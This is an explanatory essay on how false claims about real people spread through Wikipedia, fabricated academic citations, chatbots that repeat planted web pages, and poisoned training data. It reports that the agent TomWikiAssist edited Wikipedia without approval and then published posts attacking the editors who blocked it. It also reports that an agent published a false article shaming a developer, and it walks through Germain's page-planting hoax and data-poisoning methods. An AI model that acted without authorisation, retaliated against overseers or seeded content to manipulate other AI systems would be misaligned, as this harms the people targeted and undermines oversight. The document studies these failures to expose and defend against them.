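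An anonymous editor removed the falsehood about Seigenthaler before its writer confessed. Page reports in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography* that Brian Chase, a manager at a delivery company in Nashville, brought Seigenthaler a letter of apology. Chase said he had meant the text as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia.

Wikipedia tightened its rules after this. Since January 2006, only users with an account have been able to create articles on the English edition. Editors also adopted a policy on biographies of living people that requires them to remove contentious claims without a good source immediately, before any discussion. Blogs and other self-published pages don't count as sources about a living person unless that person wrote them. The policy would have justified deleting the false claim about Seigenthaler on sight. It protects people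 much less once a newspaper has printed a false claim, because editors generally accept newspapers as sources.

Few of these checks exist for an agent's blog post. Other people can't edit the post, and the agent doesn't have to cite sources. Rathbun's article did have something like an edit history, because the agent kept its files in a public code repository, but a repository's owner can rewrite or delete its history. The operator's confession was anonymous and came without logs, so it was harder to check than Fitzgerald's. Wikipedia's policy on living people applies only if an editor tries to cite the post as a source about Shambaugh, which the policy should prevent.

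### Wikipedia's rules on AI text and agents

English Wikipedia now prohibits most AI-written text. Its first guideline on such text, dated 24 November 2025, only told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors accepted a stricter version on 20 March 2026, after reports about AI text had begun to overwhelm them. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

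A Wikipedia guideline now bars editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) quotes two exceptions: editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages, and they may accept its basic copyedits to their own writing after checking them, as long as it adds no content of its own. Because the rule is a guideline, occasional exceptions are possible, but Wikipedia's page on large language models calls it a "near-blanket ban".

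Each language edition of Wikipedia sets its own rules. German Wikipedia voted in February 2026 to ban AI-generated articles, with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. By contrast, an AI model writes the articles on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's company xAI.

Agents that edit by themselves raise a separate problem. In early March 2026, an agent with the username TomWikiAssist began writing articles on English Wikipedia. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Gizmodo reports that, by the agent's own account, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

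Wikipedia has long required anyone who runs an automated account to get approval first. According to the security company Malwarebytes, a volunteer noticed what looked like AI writing and questioned the agent, which replied that it was an AI and had no approval. Editors then blocked it. One of them also tried, without success, a string of characters meant to make Claude stop. This was apparently the same trick that Shambaugh's readers suspected on GitHub. The agent then published blog posts criticising the editors involved.

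The bot rule worked here because a volunteer recognised the agent's writing style and the agent answered truthfully. An agent that had a less recognisable style, or that denied being an agent, might have kept editing. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes editors disagreeing about whether the rule against "bot-like editing" already covers agents.

Neither rule stops AI-written claims from reaching Wikipedia through the press. While Ars Technica's article on Shambaugh was still online, a human editor could have cited it and repeated one of its invented quotations without breaking any rule on AI text, as long as the editor wrote the whole edit by hand.

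## A non-existent paper attributed to two real researchers

A false claim can gain authority from a single line in an academic paper's reference list, just as it can from a newspaper. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found such a line in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It falsely credited him with a 2021 paper called "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) writes that he researches those topics and had published in the cited journal, but never wrote the paper.

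He searched the web and found another version with the same title. It falsely named Nelli Piattoeva as his co-author and gave a different journal, the year 2022 and pages 3515 to 3531. He and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write this paper and have never written for that journal. He then turned to Google Scholar. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, reports that the non-existent paper had 43 citations there.

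Williamson spotted the mistake at once because the paper was attributed to him. Other readers had little reason to doubt the attribution, since the paper was close to something he might have written.

### From a model's output to a search result

Language models often build false references from real parts. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, analyze one that a model produced in a 2025 study. The listed first author had published on the topic and had written with the co-authors before. The title reused words from their real titles, and the volume and page numbers were plausible for the journal. "Education governance and datafication" fits this pattern because it is attributed to two real collaborators and its subject is one they both work on. A model can produce a reference like this even if it was never given false information.

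The next step is for an author to publish the false reference, which one author has confirmed doing in another case. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, received a notice that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The reference resembled his 2021 preprint (a paper posted online without formal publication) but wrongly listed Nature as the journal. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a language model's suggestion and was added inadvertently. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. No author is known to have made a similar admission about citing the paper falsely credited to Williamson and Piattoeva.

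Tay writes that reviewers and editors rarely check whether every cited work exists. Editors can also cite non-existent works themselves. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes a May 2026 editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were to non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The editorial paraphrased someone else's real article but attributed the passage to Brendan Cantwell, a researcher at Michigan State University, citing a paper he did not write.

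Google Scholar then reads the printed reference list and tries to match each reference to a work already in its index. When it finds no match, it may create a citation-only record, built entirely from other papers' references to the work. The record counts citations but has no abstract and usually no link to a full text. These records are useful for real works that Google Scholar can't access, such as books that exist only in print. Tay suspects that a work gets such a record only after several papers cite it.

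The next author to search the subject sees a title, two credible names and a citation count, and may add another citation without looking for the text. Tay points to a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it. This is a form of citogenesis in which a search engine's record, rather than a newspaper article, makes the false claim look credible.

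Chatbots usually can't see the non-existent paper's Google Scholar record, because the site blocks automated visitors, but they can find papers that cite the paper. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate it, the chatbot confidently answered that the paper existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had merely cited it. The paid version sometimes called the paper fake, after finding a post about it by Williamson and Piattoeva on the social network Bluesky, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. People who asked ChatGPT about the paper therefore did not reliably learn of the researchers' public denial, although it was already online.

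Search tools built for academics avoid most of this problem. Tay describes a design in which each stored passage has an identifier and the model may cite only identifiers. An ordinary program checks that each cited identifier exists and fills in the author, title and journal from the database, so the model never writes these details. In a later test of 100 references, Tay found that such tools almost never invented one. They can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

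### Copied, or invented many times

The 43 citations could mean that one false reference spread by copying, or that models repeatedly invented it. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) examined 137 papers, found through Google Scholar and Google, that cited the non-existent paper in some form. Nearly 30 percent of cases were duplicate versions. The study concludes that models assembled the references from real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

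The variety among versions is the best evidence that the reference was invented more than once. People who copy a reference may get a digit wrong, but they seldom replace the journal and add an author. Williamson's two versions share little beyond the title and his name. Still, some versions may be altered copies, since an author could copy the reference and then have a chatbot format the list. Naddaf and Quill warn that models sometimes alter references even when authors use the models only for formatting.

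Identical versions are hard to interpret too. Before chatbots existed, if two papers gave the same false page numbers, one had almost certainly copied the other or both had copied a third. Now their authors may have asked the same model similar questions and received the same answer. Different models can also give the same false answer. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on researchers who found that models invent certain names, such as Elena Vasquez, consistently enough to help identify AI-written papers.

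The study also tested a version of ChatGPT that it calls 5-mini. With web search off, the model described the non-existent paper as genuine, but with search on it answered that the paper did not exist. When asked how it had arrived at an answer, it described recognising patterns in texts. That explanation is probably roughly right, but it is weak evidence, because a model cannot look up how it produced an earlier answer.

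In a more useful experiment, AI wrote ten essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were genuine or partly accurate, but 9.2 percent were invented, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the reference to the non-existent paper. So AI can produce that version while writing about the subject, which makes it more plausible that AI invented the reference repeatedly. But the study describes invented references as a problem that persists despite web access, so the model may have been able to search the web and might have found this reference in a published paper. Repeating the experiment with search off, on a model trained before any of the 137 papers appeared, would rule out that possibility.

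Both processes probably played a part. Repeated invention better explains the many versions, and copying may explain some of the duplicates. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

### Is the reference older than chatbots?

Tay objects that people were citing non-existent papers long before language models, and that this reference may be an example. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He suggests that someone misremembered a paper or merged two similar ones. Williamson and Piattoeva had published work on related topics in 2019 and 2020 that someone could have confused.

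The dates don't support this very well. The versions that Williamson found date the non-existent paper to 2021 and 2022, and nobody writing in 2019 could have cited a paper from either year. Tay allows that the citing paper's date may be wrong, since the citing papers came from very poor sources. Or it may have cited something else, perhaps a real paper under a garbled title, that Google Scholar grouped with the false reference. A citing paper that really appeared in 2021 would be better evidence for Tay, but he doubts that date as well. An archived copy from before late 2022 would show that the reference is older than ChatGPT.

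Tay is right about the general point. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a non-existent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had almost 400 citations five years before ChatGPT. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, explains that it began as the publisher Elsevier's example of how to format references. It then got into real reference lists through sloppy writing and checking, and possibly a software bug.

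However, such careless errors alone can't explain the timing of the recent increase. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match to any known work stayed fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, rose sharply in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. Papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

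### How common invented references are

Zhao and colleagues treated the rate before ChatGPT as ordinary error, such as bad formatting or works missing from the databases, and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint site arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 0.27 percent in a sample of journal papers from PubMed Central. On SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law, it was 1.91 percent. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

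Most of the affected papers contained only a few non-existent references, scattered among genuine ones. The researchers estimate that 78.8 percent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Reviewers also missed most of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 percent of which remained in the published versions. ArXiv has since announced one-year bans for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, including invented references.

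Naddaf and Quill counted publications instead of references. Working with the company Grounded AI, Nature's news team ran more than 4,000 publications issued by five large publishers in 2025 through a tool that looks for faulty references. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, the references in 22 were genuine, and 13 were unclear. If the rate across the full sample held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would contain a reference to a work that does not seem to exist.

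That figure is rough and probably low. The tool flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, and smaller publishers have less money to check references. But a person could have made some of the errors. The two totals look similar, but one counts references in four collections and the other counts publications across all fields.

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues may also leave out false references that have spread widely. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, which is a sensible rule for real but obscure works. "Education governance and datafication" has 43 citations, so it could pass as real under this rule. In a separate check, they found that references to non-existent publications that already had a Google Scholar entry had become much more common since 2024.

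Models are more likely to give this false credit to well-known researchers. Real authors named in invented references had on average 68.8 percent more publications than authors in comparable genuine references. Models therefore invent things about prominent people as well as obscure ones like the bookbinder Brankovar. A model was probably trained on plenty of text linking Williamson's name to datafication, and produced another title on that subject.

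### Whether it has entered training data

Nobody has shown that the false reference to Williamson and Piattoeva entered any model's training data. Zhao and colleagues write that developers often train models on the same open collections of papers, and that future models will therefore learn today's invented references. That is plausible, but they did not search a training corpus for these references or test whether a model had learned one.

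Tay thinks it unlikely that models learn such errors in training, because they make up too small a part of the text. The *Hubble* experiments give his view some support, since models trained on larger corpora showed weaker recall. The 137 papers are also split among many versions, so each version appears less often. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do, and 43 citations is not many. But varied wording can help a model learn a claim, and all the versions share a title and Williamson's name. A model might learn to associate the two without learning any page numbers.

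ChatGPT's statement that the paper was genuine is not enough to show that it was trained on the false reference, because a model might classify any well-formed reference as genuine. Researchers could check this by asking about equally plausible references that have never appeared in print. If the model classified those as genuine just as often, its answer about Williamson's supposed paper would not be evidence that it was trained on the reference.

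Tay suggests testing whether models produce old non-existent references more often than one would expect. The Elsevier example looks suitable because a person made it up and many papers had repeated it before chatbots existed, though a model could have learned it from Elsevier's formatting instructions rather than from the papers that mistakenly cited it. The Williamson reference is harder to test because a model can apparently invent it unaided. Even if a newer model produced the exact reference with search off, that would not show where the reference came from. Searching an open training corpus could at least show whether it contains any of the 137 papers.

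## Chatbots that repeated false claims found by web search

A false claim that a chatbot finds by searching the web is easier to trace than one it learned in training, because the page is usually still online and the answer often links to it. In early 2026, journalists traced false claims about real people from two websites into several chatbots. An AI model had written the claims on one site, and a reporter had planted those on the other to see what would happen.

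### False statements about a historian

Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025, and Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles the next day. xAI's model generates them from Wikipedia and other material on the web. In *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) judged that Grokipedia's articles were less carefully sourced and checked for accuracy than Wikipedia's.

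That November, the Guardian asked Sir Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, to test the site. He found that his entry was almost entirely false. According to Crypto News Navigator, a weak source retelling the Guardian's report, the entry was wrong about who supervised his doctorate, what his thesis was about and his position as Regius professor of history at Cambridge. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, also describes Evans's test and his criticisms.

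The errors about Evans were mundane, like the quotations that ChatGPT invented and attributed to Shambaugh. A wrong thesis topic does little harm to a famous scholar, and few readers would think to check it. Nobody has established whether Grok copied these errors from a web page or made them up.

Evans blamed the site's treatment of sources, saying it gave chatroom comments the same standing as serious scholarship. Its entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated falsehoods that Speer himself had spread about his past, although historians had already corrected them. EDMO points out that Wikipedia grades its sources, warns editors who cite an unreliable one and blocks links to the worst.

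In January 2026, the Guardian tested whether ChatGPT was using Grokipedia. ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions. Fewer than nine answers may have cited it, since one answer can contain several citations.

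ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in answers about obscure subjects, such as Iran's political institutions, its Basij militia and the ownership of large foundations. In one answer, it made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about the Iranian state's links to a telephone company, MTN-Irancell. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Nor did it do so on media bias against Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Thousands of established pages cover those subjects, so ChatGPT had far more alternatives to Grokipedia.

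When the Guardian asked about Evans, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and repeated claims about him that earlier reporting had shown to be false. Neither of these two accounts specifies the claims, so the claims may not be the errors that Evans found in November. But the case partly meets the fourth test of claim laundering, survival of correction, because ChatGPT repeated the claims after someone had publicly corrected them. It would fully meet the test if someone had also corrected Grokipedia's entry and the old version had kept coming back.

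OpenAI replied that its model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and uses safety filters to avoid showing links associated with severe harms. That doesn't address the errors about Evans, because a filter for severe harms might block instructions for making a weapon but would let through a page that gets a historian's career wrong.

The Guardian's test was too small, and its questions too carefully chosen, to estimate how often ChatGPT relied on Grokipedia. Accounts of the test also disagree about whether ChatGPT cited Grokipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* says that it did not list Grokipedia as a source, whereas the other two accounts describe citations. If heise online is right about even some answers, those would pass the third test, repetition without origin. Even an answer that linked to Grokipedia did not show where the errors about Evans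 came from, since Grokipedia's own source for them is unknown.

Other chatbots used Grokipedia too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions similar reports about Claude. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes The Verge, which found citations in Perplexity, Microsoft's tools, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results). The Verge called Grokipedia a minor source overall, and later figures support this. According to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), the marketing software company Ahrefs counted 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. But these totals cover all subjects, so they reveal little about obscure ones, where the Guardian found most of its examples.

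Engadget's coverage also introduced an ambiguity about Evans by describing him as "an expert witness during a libel trial for Holocaust denier David Irving". Evans testified against Irving, but a reader could think he testified on Irving's side. A chatbot that summarised the sentence carelessly could make a false claim far more damaging to Evans than a wrong thesis topic, and cite an established technology site for it.

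### A false ranking of hot-dog eaters

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a more controlled test in February 2026. He had heard from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (making pages rank higher in search results), that a single blog post could change what chatbots told people. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. In it, he falsely ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He also listed invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

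Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the false ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the Google products copied his text almost word for word. Claude did not repeat the claim, which Gizmodo says may be because it was more discerning or just slower to find the page. A test that checks only the answer can't show whether a chatbot rejected the page or never retrieved it.

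The chatbots sometimes warned that the ranking might be a joke. After Germain added "this is not satire" to his page, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This is only an impression, because he gave no count of answers before and after the change. If it is right, the chatbots were treating the page's own assurance as evidence for a ranking that Germain had made up. An agent that publishes a false accusation could also add that it has verified every fact.

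Germain also published a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, all of whom he had invented. When Scientific American interviewed him, the presenter searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview named the officers and gave their cities and tricks.

The chatbots retrieved the page containing the ranking from the web. The ranking appeared in their answers within a day, far too soon for a company to have trained and released a new model on it. As Landymore explains in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, AI tools search the web for answers that their training data lacks, and nothing in that data ranked journalists as hot-dog eaters. Some commentators wrongly attributed the answers to training. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Germain at length in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), and Gizmodo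 also suggested that companies were feeding scraped pages into their models without vetting.

### After the hoax became news

The chatbots' answers changed within days of Germain revealing the trick. *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (eDiscovery Today, 23 February 2026) reports that ChatGPT now answered that there was no known ranking. Gemini still mentioned Germain's article but called it satirical. Gemini had probably found some of the news coverage, since Germain had written on the page that it was not satire.

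Reports conflict on whether the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews. When Gizmodo asked, the overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, it described a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain or link to his blog or his BBC report. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item dated 24 February, reported that the trick still worked. Both reports may be right, because the same system can give different answers when a question is reworded or asked again later.

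A reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok on 25 February. The answer opened with the false claim that Germain was the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion", followed by an explanation that he had made up the contest. Someone who read only the first line would have seen the false claim without the explanation.

The answers may have improved because so many people had written about the hoax, and not because the companies had fixed the problem. A search that had returned only Germain's page now also returned news reports calling it false. ChatGPT's behaviour fits this explanation. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it called the ranking misleading or humorous and linked to Germain's page and several follow-ups. The invented police officers attracted less coverage, and Germain wrote in his BBC report that chatbots were still praising one of them when he last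 checked. The AI Overview that would not name Germain is harder to explain by news coverage, and Google may have intervened there.

Without the false page, ChatGPT sometimes still answered the question. When Gizmodo asked for the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, it listed four of the best-known people in the field and labelled the list hypothetical. For eDiscovery Today, it similarly guessed at five journalists. A chatbot that stops retrieving a false claim about someone may therefore start inventing one, and it may not always label the claim as hypothetical.

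Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take Germain's title. She published an article claiming that she had won another invented contest, held later and, as Germain remembers it, in Paris. But a chatbot, either Google's or ChatGPT, still named Germain as champion. He suggested that his claim had more support online, from his own page, a few other blog posts and his BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was untrue.

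If he is right, the article that exposed the false claim also helped keep it ahead of a newer one. This is a problem for anyone correcting the record, since a correction normally has to mention the false claim. But his explanation is a guess about one failed attempt. Her page may not have been indexed in time, or the chatbot may have given less weight to a second joke on a subject that was already notorious.

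### How retrieval selects pages

A page must pass two stages of selection before its content appears in a chatbot's answer. First, a search engine ranks pages by how well they match the chatbot's query and by signs of quality, many of which concern the whole site. According to Google's published rules, its search engine generally presumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its site. This is sensible for a page nobody has linked to yet, but it also gives a false statement on an established news site an initial advantage based on the site's other pages.

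In a data void, a search engine has few pages to rank, so even the first result may be a bad one. Gizmodo noted that Google's records showed no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. Without searches, nobody had had a reason to write about the subject. Germain's title also matched the question almost word for word. His page could therefore come first even if the search engine had not rated it as reliable.

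In the second stage, the model reads some of the pages and selects what to use. When several independent pages cover the subject, it can compare them and detect that one disagrees with the rest. With only one page, it can judge the claims only by the text and what it learned in training. Germain's article was fluent, specific and directly on the subject, and nothing in it was impossible. A false accusation against the bookbinder Brankovar would have the same advantages. Two or three pages copied from one another can be worse than one, because they look like independent confirmation.

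Germain recommends relying on AI for questions on which many sources agree, such as what Plato's main ideas were, but not for product recommendations, breaking news or local businesses. Questions about a private person are more like those about a local business, because few sources cover either. Famous people can be affected too, because a data void depends on the question as well as the person. Thousands of pages mention Evans, but very few mention who supervised his doctorate, so one wrong encyclopedia entry can dominate the results for that question.

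Ordinary search engines have always returned bad pages too, but people used to make the final selection themselves. Someone who found Germain's ranking through a normal search would see that it was on Germain's own website and might suspect bias. A chatbot repeats the ranking in its own words, and any link to the source is easy to ignore. Landymore cites a study in which people were 58 percent less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it. Ray told the BBC that AI chatbots are now much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

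Companies already exploit this. Germain cites research on questions about the best product or service of some kind. In about 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Gizmodo describes how a brand of cannabis sweets got an AI tool to repeat the brand's false claim that its product had no side effects. The same technique would work for a false claim about a competitor's owner.

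### AI-written pages behind ordinary answers

Germain and the Guardian chose their questions to find a weakness, whereas *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026) used questions that people had really asked chatbots. The researchers collected 712 questions in English: 280 about the environment, 257 about health and 175 about politics. They left out questions that focused on countries other than the United States. They submitted each question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages that ordinary users see. The 2,848 answers linked to 26,266 different pages.

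The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these pages, or 73 percent. Many of the rest were PDFs, videos or images. They ran the text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote it, and it classified 3,056 pages, about 16 percent, as AI-written. (The paper's closing pages round this up to one in five, which its own figures don't support.)

| Chatbot | Share of cited pages that Pangram classified as AI-written |
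| --- | --- |
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

These shares are probably too low. ChatGPT's, for example, is 765 of the 10,453 pages it cited, and that total includes pages whose text the researchers could not extract. Pangram also misses some AI text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts prepared for the study, but it classified as human 31 percent of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Humans may have written some of those, since nobody could confirm who wrote each article. If Pangram missed AI text at that rate everywhere, the true share for the whole sample would be about 23 percent instead of 16.

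The 25 sites that the chatbots cited most, led by Wikipedia, accounted for nearly a quarter of all citations but only 2.9 percent of the AI-written pages. The rest of those pages were spread across many sites, most of which the chatbots cited only once or twice. A company could drop Grokipedia from its results with one decision, but blocking a few large sites would leave most of these pages in place.

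Readers would also have had trouble recognising the pages as AI-written. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found no notice that AI had helped to write the text. Factually, which had 28 flagged pages in the sample, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that accuracy is hard, but it does so on its home page, where a chatbot user may never look.

The audit did not check whether any of the pages were accurate, and AI-written text can be correct. Some flagged pages came from PubMed Central, an archive of medical research papers run by the US government, and may be genuine studies whose authors used a model to improve their English. The questions also weren't about private individuals. The audit is evidence that chatbots regularly build answers on AI-written pages without telling the user, which would have to happen for an agent's article to reach users this way. It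 didn't measure how often those pages contain false claims about people.

### How fast a source can disappear

Grokipedia's later history is the best evidence that a site's visibility in search engines and chatbots can fall quickly. The site rose rapidly in Google's rankings until January 2026 and then fell. On 10 February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported that the site was losing visibility in both Google and ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported that by April it had also fallen in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and an August update to that article reported further drops.

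The marketing company Stan Ventures estimated that mentions of Grokipedia in AI Overviews peaked at 1,000 a day on 10 January and fell to 132 a day by 1 April. Such estimates are rough, and Stan Ventures dates the first mentions to early October 2025, several weeks before Grokipedia existed. But other companies measured the same decline with their own data.

Grokipedia's demotion in Google Search seems to have affected several chatbots because they depend on that search engine. Peec AI, which sells software for tracking citations, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI products cited Grokipedia less at the same time as it lost its Google ranking. Peec AI concludes that ChatGPT makes extensive use of Google Search. Ray's *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* examined eleven other sites that lost Google traffic between 20 January and 16 February 2026. Their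 traffic from ordinary search fell by 26.7 percent on average. Citations fell by 27.8 percent in ChatGPT and 23.8 percent in AI Mode, but by only 2.9 percent in Perplexity, which probably relies mostly on other search engines.

Eleven sites are a small sample, and the figures show only that the declines coincided. Still, they suggest that one decision at Google can lead several chatbots to stop citing a false page within weeks, and that a chatbot using a different search engine may keep citing it.

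Nobody has shown that Google demoted Grokipedia for being inaccurate. Search Engine Roundtable describes a pattern at other sites that publish AI-written pages in bulk, which surge in Google's results and then drop as Google's systems adjust. The demotion would have hidden Grokipedia's correct articles along with its false ones. It would not help someone whose false biography was on a small blog or a reputable newspaper's website.

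Correcting the page itself was harder. Grokipedia lets readers suggest edits, which its AI model reviews, but Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) reports that the site had stopped processing them. The legal publication Lawfare discovered this after suggesting that Grokipedia mention SpaceX's 12 June stock-market launch, which was undisputed. Other users had made the same suggestion. Masnick and Moody's *grokipedia*, a collection of Techdirt posts about the site, quotes Lawfare's finding that their requests were still "in review", some since the day after the launch. Anyone who reported a false statement about themselves in those months would have faced the same delay.

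Grokipedia began rechecking articles and handling suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report. The journalist Bill Adair, who read Grokipedia's articles about himself, still found the site full of errors in November (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). He also credits its AI with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. An agent's blog post would probably be in such a corner, so the AI could pick up false claims from it. Developers may also train later models on Grokipedia's articles, including their errors.

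### What the companies changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google revised its spam policies, the rules websites must follow to appear in its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that the definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The revision added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones covered AI answers (PPC Land, 2026).

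Google's spam rules fit Germain's page well, since he wrote it to manipulate the answers. They are harder to apply to an agent's attack on a real person, and a false and damaging article can comply with all of them. Google defines spam by its purpose, which is to deceive users or to push content up the results. Rathbun wrote its article to shame Shambaugh, and nothing suggests that the agent had search rankings in mind. Google also prohibits using AI to produce many pages that aim to gain rankings without helping readers, but that rule doesn't cover a single blog post.

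Anyone can report a page to Google as spam. Google says in its policy that it will use such reports to improve its detection systems, but it doesn't promise to remove the page. Brankovar could report the false post about the atlas and might still find it in the search results the next day.

OpenAI's changes are harder for outsiders to track. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports, using data from the company Promptwatch, that the discussion site Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83 percent to 0.52 percent in little more than a week in August 2026. Its share in AI Overviews fell by only 11 percent. Promptwatch thought OpenAI had probably changed how ChatGPT selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. If OpenAI did make such a change, tests of which pages ChatGPT repeats, including those by the Guardian and Germain,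 can be out of date within days.

These measures affect what a search returns, but none of them removes copies of a page that a crawler has already stored for training.

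## Measuring whether planted text survives into training data

Outsiders rarely learn which crawled pages leading AI companies keep for training, so researchers have used public crawls and open-source filtering software to estimate how likely planted text is to survive.

Most early research on data poisoning (placing text or images in training data so that the trained model behaves or answers differently) assumed that the planted material would get into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would. They began with ten image collections that were lists of web addresses. Some of the domain names had expired, and for less than 60 dollars a year anyone could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 percent of a collection.

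They also studied Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic snapshots. A snapshot keeps any false sentence that is in an article when it is copied, even if an editor removes the sentence minutes later. They estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into the stored copies of 6.5 percent of English articles, assuming that Wikipedia did nothing to limit rapid editing. The median for other languages was 8.2 percent. False text can also enter a snapshot without any planning. The invented quotation in Maurice Jarre's article stayed up for more than a day in 2009, and a snapshot taken during that time would have preserved it as Jarre's own words.

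Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data themselves, and they found no sign of a real attack in the two image collections they checked. Six of the ten collections have since added digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed image. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections editors make in that time. Of the bad edits that editors eventually reversed, about half lasted more than five minutes but only a tenth lasted more than a day.

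### An estimate for public comments

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. To study the rest of the web, Graf and colleagues chose pages where readers can comment. Posting on real sites could have harmed their users, so the researchers simulated it. They took pages that Common Crawl had stored in December 2025, replaced the readers' comments with short planted texts, and ran the altered pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

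Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

chance of inclusion = chance that a page carries comments × chance that text extraction keeps the comment × chance that the page then passes the filters

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous step. With the measured values, the product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) The last factor combines three filters, so the whole path has five steps:

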